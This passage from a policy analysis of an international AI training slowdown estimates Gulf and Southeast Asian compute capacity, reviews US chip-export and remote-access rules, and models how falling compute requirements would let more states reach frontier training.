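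Even that first part is large compared with a training threshold. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a similar site in Abu Dhabi would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

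Saudi Arabia has announced even more capacity but has built far less. Its main AI company, Humain, which belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund, aims for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes an Nvidia order that comes to 84 megawatts, about 5% of the 2027 target. Only 14 megawatts of that, some 6,000 chips, were due in 2026. At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, builders broke ground in September on a site whose first phase is designed for 360 megawatts. Its first tenant expects to move in from the end of 2027.

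The table uses the same 50% utilisation as the earlier estimates and treats each site's chips as one machine.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 250,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 1.25 million | 2 days | 19 days |
| Humain's first 6,000 chips | 15,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Malaysian sites with probable Chinese tenants | at least 650,000 | 4 days | 5 weeks |

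The times for Malaysia underestimate how long any single run would take, because the chips there are spread over several sites. The figure for the full gigawatt at Stargate is probably too low, since newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity.

### The Iran war

In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and hit a third in Bahrain. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

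By September the Emirati government was revising the 5-gigawatt plan, six people told Reuters (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists protections under discussion, including missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned.

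The war has probably delayed the Gulf build-out without ending it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime returns of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found the highest returns in the UAE. With a six-month war delay, costlier construction and war insurance, returns in the UAE fall to about 1.7% below those in the United States. With a year's delay and even higher costs, they fall to 7.8% below, and the UAE drops to sixth place. They call these scenarios highly uncertain.

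Splitting one campus into a dozen smaller sites would make the chips less useful for frontier training, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together. But inspectors would have more places to visit, and underground sites would be harder to spot in satellite images. A large site's electricity use would still reveal it. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the data centres in the UAE do today.

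### Washington's hold on the Gulf

American companies have a large role in the Gulf sites but do not control them alone. G42 leads the Abu Dhabi project. The Saudi firm DataVolt will own and operate the Oxagon site, and the site's first tenant is Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam. A training run at Oxagon could therefore fall under Saudi, Dutch and American law at once.

The United States has had more leverage through chip licences. Since 2023 companies have needed its permission to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Emirati and Saudi companies that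 want future chips have good reason to keep such promises.

This hold weakens once the chips arrive, because 250,000 H100-equivalents could cross a fixed training threshold repeatedly without another shipment.

The Emirati government could stop such a run more easily than Washington. State-backed companies plan the country's power stations, its grid and much of its demand, so the government could cut off a data centre's electricity no matter who owned the chips inside.

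### India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil

Other countries could host large training runs, but most would need time to build the data centres. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the UAE (before any war delay), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries they studied take two to three years. These figures exclude the time it takes to secure land and permits first. A slowdown of less than two years therefore has to cover only sites that are already running or under construction.

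**Canada** and **India** are the most attractive of the four to investors. Canada ranks third or fourth of the ten in the Carnegie model and India fifth. India would move up to second if it could build a year faster, but it has built slowly so far. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai after buying the land. The study describes a site of that size as too small for frontier training now, but with Abilene's chips the site could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks.

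**South Korea** matters much more as a maker of memory chips than as a host. In June 2026 it had no major AI cluster publicly known to be running, which suggests that rankings placing it in the world's top ten rely on planned sites. **Brazil** is the least well documented, and the Carnegie study leaves it out. American officials worry more that chips sent there will end up in China than that Brazil will train a frontier model.

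Canada and South Korea are close American allies with a lot to lose from a dispute over chips. India is less closely tied to Washington and its economy could support very large sites, so it is the most likely of the four to become a problem for a slowdown lasting three years or more.

### How much leaks through Southeast Asia

The best evidence of leakage so far comes from Southeast Asia. The United States has barred Chinese companies from buying its best AI chips since 2022, but they have still obtained the chips' computing power in the region by smuggling and renting them.

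The smuggling estimate given earlier, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and covers every route into China. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, and the upper end would be more than half. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate was 452,000. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips alone total nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of them in court.

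Two cases make up most of that total. In the first, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators have not established where the rest went. ChinaTalk reports that the American government has confirmed a criminal investigation of the company.

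Trade records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. This assumes that the missing servers were all AI servers of a similar kind. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as goods that only passed through Malaysian ports.

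Renting has supplied at least as much. Chinese companies get between a fifth and a quarter of their computing power from data centres abroad, according to the estimates in the earlier count of the world's chips. About three-quarters of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to the Institute for Progress estimates in UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Rented chips are more useful for training than their overall share suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that about a third of the computing power Chinese labs could use to train their most advanced models is rented.

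ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips China was renting. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision.

These figures probably overstate how much training would move abroad during a slowdown that China had joined, since Beijing would be telling these companies to stop. They may understate it if American developers were also looking for somewhere to train.

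### How Washington's list of risky states changed

The United States has tried several ways of deciding which hosts need export controls. A year after restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, it began requiring licences for exports to more countries, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list. As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

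In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule that covered every country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND explained its three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Canada and South Korea, could buy chips freely.
- Most other countries, including the Gulf states, India, Brazil and Malaysia, could buy them within limits.
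- China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states could buy none.

A buyer in the middle tier could get up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents fairly easily. Beyond that, each country was capped at about 50,000, except for companies that joined a programme for trusted data centres. Those companies had to account for their chips twice a year, accept on-site inspections, and protect the parameters of the models they ran.

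A country that bought its full allowance of 50,000 chips could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. The caps would therefore have held back a large national programme but not a single run of that size. Heim also noted that the rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. But the rule's inspections were close to what a slowdown would need from hosts, because inspectors would have established where the chips were and kept checking that they stayed there.

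The Trump administration never enforced the rule and dropped it in May 2025, after protests from chip companies and partner governments. Its replacement, filed on November 16, 2026, covers fewer countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Department can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

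According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the older licence requirements, and the Gulf states remain under them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals involving only companies the government has approved in advance. The rule's own summary does not mention the UAE.

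The bigger change is that the rule applies to renting, so a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide companies from China, or from other arms-embargoed states, with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 760 H100s, which would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Sites that share their work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. The control also covers chips that are already installed. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets the rule as requiring owners to get permission before they start renting existing chips to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

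The rule still has large gaps. Chinese companies can rent computing power without a licence for systems that only recommend products or videos, and the rule doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. It estimates that blocking each 10% of China's rented computing power would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, blocking half would delay it by five or six months.

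### Full participants, or controls on suppliers and tenants?

The November rule comes close to testing whether a slowdown can work without the hosts' participation. Washington put obligations on chip sellers and data-centre owners without asking Malaysia to sign anything, and warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

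Pressure on a single company can work quickly. Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns. The governments of the two countries that might have hosted the chips did not have to act.

This approach would work much better if China joined the slowdown. Most of the known tenants in Johor are Chinese and would have to obey an order from Beijing, while the main tenants planned for Abu Dhabi are American. Together, the US and Chinese governments could stop most of the large developers that now rent chips abroad, even if no host country helped.

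But the November rule is aimed at Chinese tenants, and a slowdown would have to cover tenants of every nationality. An Emirati or Indian company could rent half a million chips in Johor without coming near the limit on remote access. Washington could rewrite the rule to cover any tenant above a certain size, but it might not be able to defend such a rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export at all. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority.

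An American rule also depends on someone inspecting the data centre. Nvidia's own inventory showed the gap in Megaspeed's chip count, but nobody could say with certainty where the chips had gone. American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Johor without Malaysian consent. Nvidia and other suppliers can ask to visit one, but they have a commercial interest in not finding a problem.

Controls on suppliers and tenants would therefore probably be enough to sustain a slowdown of about a year if both the United States and China joined it, with two exceptions. The UAE has its own developers and will soon have enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so it would need to accept the limit itself. Malaysia would need to let inspectors into its largest sites. If China stayed out of the slowdown, Malaysia would also have to stop Chinese tenants from training there.

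A host could do enough by registering large chip stocks, admitting inspectors, and agreeing to cut the power to any site that broke the limit, without taking on the full duties of a treaty member. Malaysia's disclosure plan is a start on registration, although its government has not said it would act on what it learns. For a slowdown of three years or more, Saudi Arabia, India and any other country that had built a large site in the meantime would have to make the same commitments.

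## How fast is the computing power needed for a given capability falling?

The computing power needed to match an existing model is probably falling about tenfold a year. The amount needed to surpass the best models is falling more slowly, perhaps three- to sixfold a year. Either figure could be badly wrong, because researchers have little good data. The faster these requirements fall, the sooner a fixed training threshold stops holding back a given capability.

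### How researchers measure it

To measure the decline, researchers fix a capability and find the smallest training run that reached it in each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, with 1/44 of the computation, so the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

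Language models are harder to measure. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, and models soon get nearly everything right on a test, so it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies, describes two ways around this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The first is to plot the model that used the least computing power at each capability level over time and fit a line. This needs hardly any theory, but there are few points to fit. The second is to fit an equation that relates capability to computing power and date. The equation in Ho's 2024 study assumes that every company's methods are equally good on a given day, which he admits is false.

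The estimated rate can depend heavily on the starting model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws lines through models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The first model in its data to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, apparently with far less computation. xAI had probably trained Grok 3 inefficiently, since nobody had invented a much better method in that week. Ho gives a more extreme case, in which GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month for a year, the total improvement would be 240-million-fold.

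The estimated rate depends just as much on the capability level chosen. In MIRI's figures, the computing power needed falls twofold a year at a score of 50 and 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, with the same method and data.

The measured rate can depend on which older design researchers use for comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared a series of ever larger modern models with two older designs. Efficiency grew about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. But the modern models were, at every size, twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, so the growth rate by that comparison was zero.

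### The estimates

The usual reference point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The computing power needed for a given level of accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), a fall of a little under threefold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason or follow instructions. Using updated data, Ho has since widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

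Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training FLOP F as follows:

C = k · ln F + b

Here b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is how much capability a developer gains from more computing power. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability C fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

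Dividing by k makes the result fragile. The Llama 2 family alone implies a rate of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Google DeepMind funded the study and two of its employees co-wrote it, though it is hard to see which way that would bias a growth rate.

MIRI's estimate, by Aaron Scher, who also led the draft agreement for a worldwide halt, is much higher. For each capability level reached between 2023 and 2025, he fitted a trend line to the training runs that each set a new low for computing power. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, using weights he chose, was about 60-fold. After considering other studies, he estimates a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

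As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training computation and did better on tests. At that pace, the computation needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. But a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out two biases. Developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and newer models reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the commenter expected the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall about 13-fold in a year, while Scher forecast a 20-fold fall. The deadline passed on September 29, 2026, but Artificial Analysis has revised its index since, so current scores can't be used to check the forecasts.

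Revisions in 2026 have not narrowed the range much. In February, Ho put the fall at about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study that is probably Ho's, since his original range works out at almost exactly that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an October paper, finds that the pre-training estimates agree with estimates from the cost of running models, which are based on price data, at about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

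Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections of each period from 2019 to 2025. The computing power needed for a given score on easy tests fell 1.57-fold a year, the lowest recent figure. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range | Time to fall tenfold |
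|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, public methods only | 1.57× | 1.49 to 1.65× | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | just under 3× | 1.5 to 64× (updated) | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1 to 50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2 to 50× | 12 months |
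| MIRI, 2025 | Matching a level already reached, Scher's overall view | 20× | 2 to 200× | 9 months |

Patel and Han's range covers only the noise in their own runs, so it looks far more certain than it is.

### Why following is faster than leading

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring two different quantities. Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the computing power needed to match a capability that already exists. Ho's two studies come closer to measuring progress at the frontier, where developers have nobody to copy.

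A follower already knows what works, and it can also use better data. Patel and Han found that better data cut the computing power needed 12-fold over the six years, while better model design and training recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Every text collection they used was public, so a developer in any country could have achieved the same reduction from data.

The follower can also distil from the leader's model, as some Chinese companies do with American ones. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed 3% of its training computation. The 3% leaves out the computation that went into the larger model, but a state trying to catch up does not have to repeat that computation, so for it the saving is real. Models already on sale can also write and test much of the follower's code.

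Some efficiency gains spread slowly between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements available to everyone made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied. But it finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing power they need for the same capability, which suggests that a good part of the progress stays inside individual companies.

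### Which rate applies to a non-participant

A non-participant would be a follower until it reached the level at which the participants had stopped, so the catch-up rate applies up to that point. Beyond it, the non-participant would have no stronger model to distil from, so the slower frontier rate would apply.

Scher's estimate of a 20-fold fall each year is probably too fast for most states, however. It tracks whichever model in the world needs the least computing power at each level of capability, and the developers of those models are among the most skilled. Several are Chinese. If China joined the slowdown, the remaining followers would be companies such as Mistral, and they would have fewer new methods to copy because the leaders would be publishing less. The participants might also restrict access to their best models. About tenfold a year therefore seems a reasonable assumption for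 a competent non-participant that can still use open-weight models and published research, and twentyfold seems a cautious one. A state with no experienced developers would do worse than either at first.

### Would the rate survive a cap on computing power?

Gundlach and colleagues give the best evidence that it would not. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

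Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gained from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to that switch and to a better balance between a model's size and its amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. The other improvements they counted help equally at every size and together raised efficiency only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year. Measured progress in methods may therefore be largely a by-product of bigger training runs, and they warn that limits on computing power, including those set by regulation, could slow it substantially.

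Developers also need large runs to find out which methods work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

There are several reasons to doubt that a cap would have so strong an effect. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a model with more than about 10^18 FLOP, so their totals depend on an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of savings and which still produced savings at a very small training size. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before he wrote, although training runs had not grown much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and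 that under a cap they would look for methods that work in small ones. DeepSeek's cheap models are consistent with this.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how fast models would improve under a cap on training size if methods kept improving at the usual rate. The most capable models in the study gained 0.55 units a year on the common scale, and 0.3 of that would have come without any growth in training size. GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4. A developer held to a fixed training size would need a little over three years to make the same gain, compared with just under two at the normal pace. The rate of 0.3 units a year is close to an upper limit on progress under a cap, because the calculation assumes that better methods help equally at every training size.

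Economists frame the same question as whether more research labour can make up for fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour easily replaces computing power in the basic version of its model, but hardly at all in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

How fast the required computing power fell would therefore depend largely on what the slowdown capped. A training threshold would still let a company spend all its chips on thousands of smaller experiments, and many improvements in data come from such experiments. A limit on a company's total computing power would do more to slow the development of better methods. Scher and colleagues assume that progress would continue under a threshold alone, which is why their draft also restricts research. A non-participant would ignore the cap, but its shortage of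 chips would have a similar effect, and it would gain less than a large developer from methods that work best at scale.

### AI systems that do research

Automated research could speed up all of these rates through a loop of recursive self-improvement. Economists summarise the loop in one number, the return to research, which is 1 if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. The loop accelerates if the return is above 1 and fades out if it is below 1.

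Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the return on research effort range from below 1 to above 1. Many assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and using Ho's estimate of tenfold would raise them several times. But they may also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, in which case the true return is lower. Ho thinks this second error matters more. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year, once AI has automated the research, at about 15%.

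Data work may be the easiest part to automate. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data were of a kind an automated researcher could find by training small models on different mixtures and keeping the best. They add that filtering web text has a limit, because no comparable new body of text is being produced. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on a different obstacle, the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining the results.

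A country outside the slowdown could still use an open-weight model to research better methods, but it would have to take the chips for this from the same stock it needed for training. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before applies to a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, so a small state should expect a much smaller speedup.

### Sudden jumps

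Some savings in computing power arrive all at once, which yearly averages hide. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimates that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7). That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a gain equivalent to about a tenfold saving on some science and mathematics tests, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, though they cost more to run.

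A jump of that size during a slowdown would let a state train a model with 10^25 FLOP that would have needed 7 × 10^25 the month before. The yearly threshold review that Anthropic proposes would be too slow to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but they would first have to notice the jump. That could be difficult, because Gundlach and colleagues expect the most valuable designs to look unremarkable in small tests. If all the participants kept to small runs, a developer outside the agreement might be the first to discover what such a design could do.

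## How many more states does that bring within reach of the frontier, and when?

If the computing power needed to match today's frontier falls tenfold a year, at least five states besides the United States and China would have enough chips to do so one year into a slowdown, and at least ten would after two years. By the third year the chips would cost a few million dollars, which almost any government could afford. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same spread would take about twice as long. These figures assume that nobody sells the other states more chips. They also leave out the need for talent, which could delay some states by more than a year.

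### The arrival time

Suppose a state has N H100-equivalents and puts them all into one training run for 100 days. At 50% utilisation, the largest run it can finish is

C = N × 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP

If the target capability takes T FLOP today and the need falls r-fold every year, it will take T / r^t FLOP after t years. The state can start once that figure has dropped to C, which happens after

t = ln(T/C) / ln(r)

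years. The run itself takes another 100 days. A state whose C already exceeds T does not have to wait.

In the table, T is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. Threefold and sixfold are estimates of progress at the frontier, tenfold is the assumption above for a competent follower, and 16-fold is the median of MIRI's catch-up trends. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025 of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, and exclude the building and electricity.

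| H100-equivalents | Price of the chips | Wait at r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.1 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | $625 million | 1.6 years | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | $156 million | 2.9 years | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 4.3 years | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | $3 million | 6.4 years | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Arrival time depends on the logarithm of the chip count, so errors in the count have a limited effect. A state with twice as many chips as analysts thought arrives seven or eight months sooner at r = 3 and less than four months sooner at r = 10. The rate matters far more, since a state with 1,000 chips waits 4.3 years at one end of the table and 1.7 years at the other.

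If today's best models took ten times as much computation (T) as the table assumes, every state would have to wait another 2.1 years at r = 3, or one more year at r = 10. To start immediately, a state would need about 1.2 million chips rather than the table's 116,000.

A state could also run its chips for longer than 100 days, but that may not let it finish sooner. At tenfold a year, a 300-day run could start almost six months earlier than a 100-day run but would finish about a month later.

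### Which states have that many chips?

Malaysia has already passed the 116,000 mark. Three sites in Johor hold nearly all of the country's known 650,000 H100-equivalents, so the largest of them must have over 200,000. The UAE will pass it when the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE open.

Further down, the record is patchy. The cluster list that Epoch AI keeps includes these machines, which were running or about to start in mid-2025:

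- Finland: 8,000 H100-equivalents, owned by Nebius
- Switzerland: 6,400, at the national supercomputing centre
- Japan: 6,100, at a government research institute
- Britain: 5,400, at the University of Bristol
- Spain: 4,500, in Barcelona
- Italy: 4,400, in Bologna

The list also has a Saudi cluster of 7,500, but its chips can only run models, not train them, so the count below includes Saudi Arabia on the basis of the company Humain's chips instead. Epoch AI puts Humain's planned first phase at 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Only about 6,000 of those chips, or 15,000 H100-equivalents, were due in 2026, so the count uses 15,000.

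These figures are all minimums. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset, an earlier edition of the same list, covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Europe certainly has more chips than the list shows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a fictional scenario about Europe and AI, puts the continent's share of the world total at roughly 5%, mostly in the Nordic countries. Five percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 750,000. If more than half of that is spread over five Nordic countries, at least one of them has more than 75,000.

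The next table combines these counts with the formula, on the assumption that no state outside the slowdown gets new chips. It excludes the United States and China.

| Years into the slowdown | Chips needed at r = 3 | States known to have them | Chips needed at r = 10 | States known to have them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116,000 | 2 | 116,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 39,000 | at least 3 | 12,000 | at least 5 |
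| 2 | 13,000 | at least 5 | 1,200 | at least 10 |
| 3 | 4,300 | at least 10 | 116 | almost any state |
| 5 | 480 | dozens, probably | 1 | anyone |

Malaysia and the UAE come within reach first, followed by at least one Nordic country, then Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and then the countries in the list above, which do so almost together. At r = 10, Finland waits 1.2 years and Italy 1.4, although Finland's machine is nearly twice as powerful.

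The true numbers are higher, because the table leaves out France, Germany, Canada, India, Singapore and Thailand. All six probably have several thousand chips, but nobody has published a firm figure. One crude way to fill the gap is to assume that chip stocks follow a pattern common in city sizes, with the second state holding half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If Malaysia is first with 650,000, fifty states would hold about 2.9 million in total, close to the 3 million that Epoch's figures leave for everyone outside the two big powers. About five states would then have 116,000 chips and about 17 would have 39,000. This is a guess, and it probably puts too many chips in the smaller countries.

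Counting states by what they can afford does not require the missing data. At r = 10, the chips needed after two years would cost about $36 million at 2025 prices. Governments have already committed several times that to single research computers. Britain announced £225 million for the Bristol machine, and Spain budgeted €151 million for Barcelona's. A state that had never bought an AI chip would still have to find a seller, so supply matters even when the chips are affordable.

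### If the stock of chips grows

When a state's stock grows g-fold a year, the wait becomes ln(T/C) / (ln r + ln g). At the recent world growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a state that starts with 1,000 chips waits 2.3 years at r = 3, compared with 4.3 years if its stock stayed fixed. At r = 10, it waits 1.5 years instead of 2.1. Cutting off the supply therefore delays the state by two years in the slow case and seven months in the fast one, so chip-making states can contribute less by refusing to sell when methods improve faster.

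Growth will probably slow. Europe 2031 projects that annual growth in world capacity, measured in gigawatts, will fall from a factor of 2.2 today to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because ASML and its suppliers can build only a limited number of EUV machines. Capacity would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Computing power would grow faster than that, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

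The announced sites show who would join if nobody cut off the supply. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's Abilene site, 116,000 H100-equivalents need a little under 100 megawatts. Europe 2031 lists planned sites above that size in 17 countries besides the United States and China:

- France, Portugal, the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and Britain
- the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil
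- Australia, Malaysia and Japan

Any of these sites could do a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with current methods. But companies may never build some of them, and the forecast assumes that they build most. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed India's largest project for 2027 and those in France and South Korea for 2028. Mistral is expected to use the French campus, which would put chips and an experienced developer in the same country.

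Chips wear out, though, which lengthens these times. There is no good public figure for how many AI chips fail each year under heavy use. If a state lost 10% of its chips a year and could not replace them, an initial stock of 1,000 would become enough after 4.8 years instead of 4.3 at r = 3, and after 2.2 years instead of 2.1 at r = 10. Even losing a quarter each year would add only about four months at r = 10. Wear would matter a great deal in a slowdown where methods had almost stopped improving, but very little otherwise.

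### Better hardware

Newer chips reduce the wait for anyone who can still buy them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Better hardware improves the first function and better methods improve the second, so the two gains multiply. The paper cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year.

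Their image recognition example can be used to check the multiplication. The cost of training a program to classify 93% of a standard set of images correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. The computation needed for that task halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for cheaper hardware gives 3.6, which is close to 3.8. The match may be partly luck, because the two trends cover different years.

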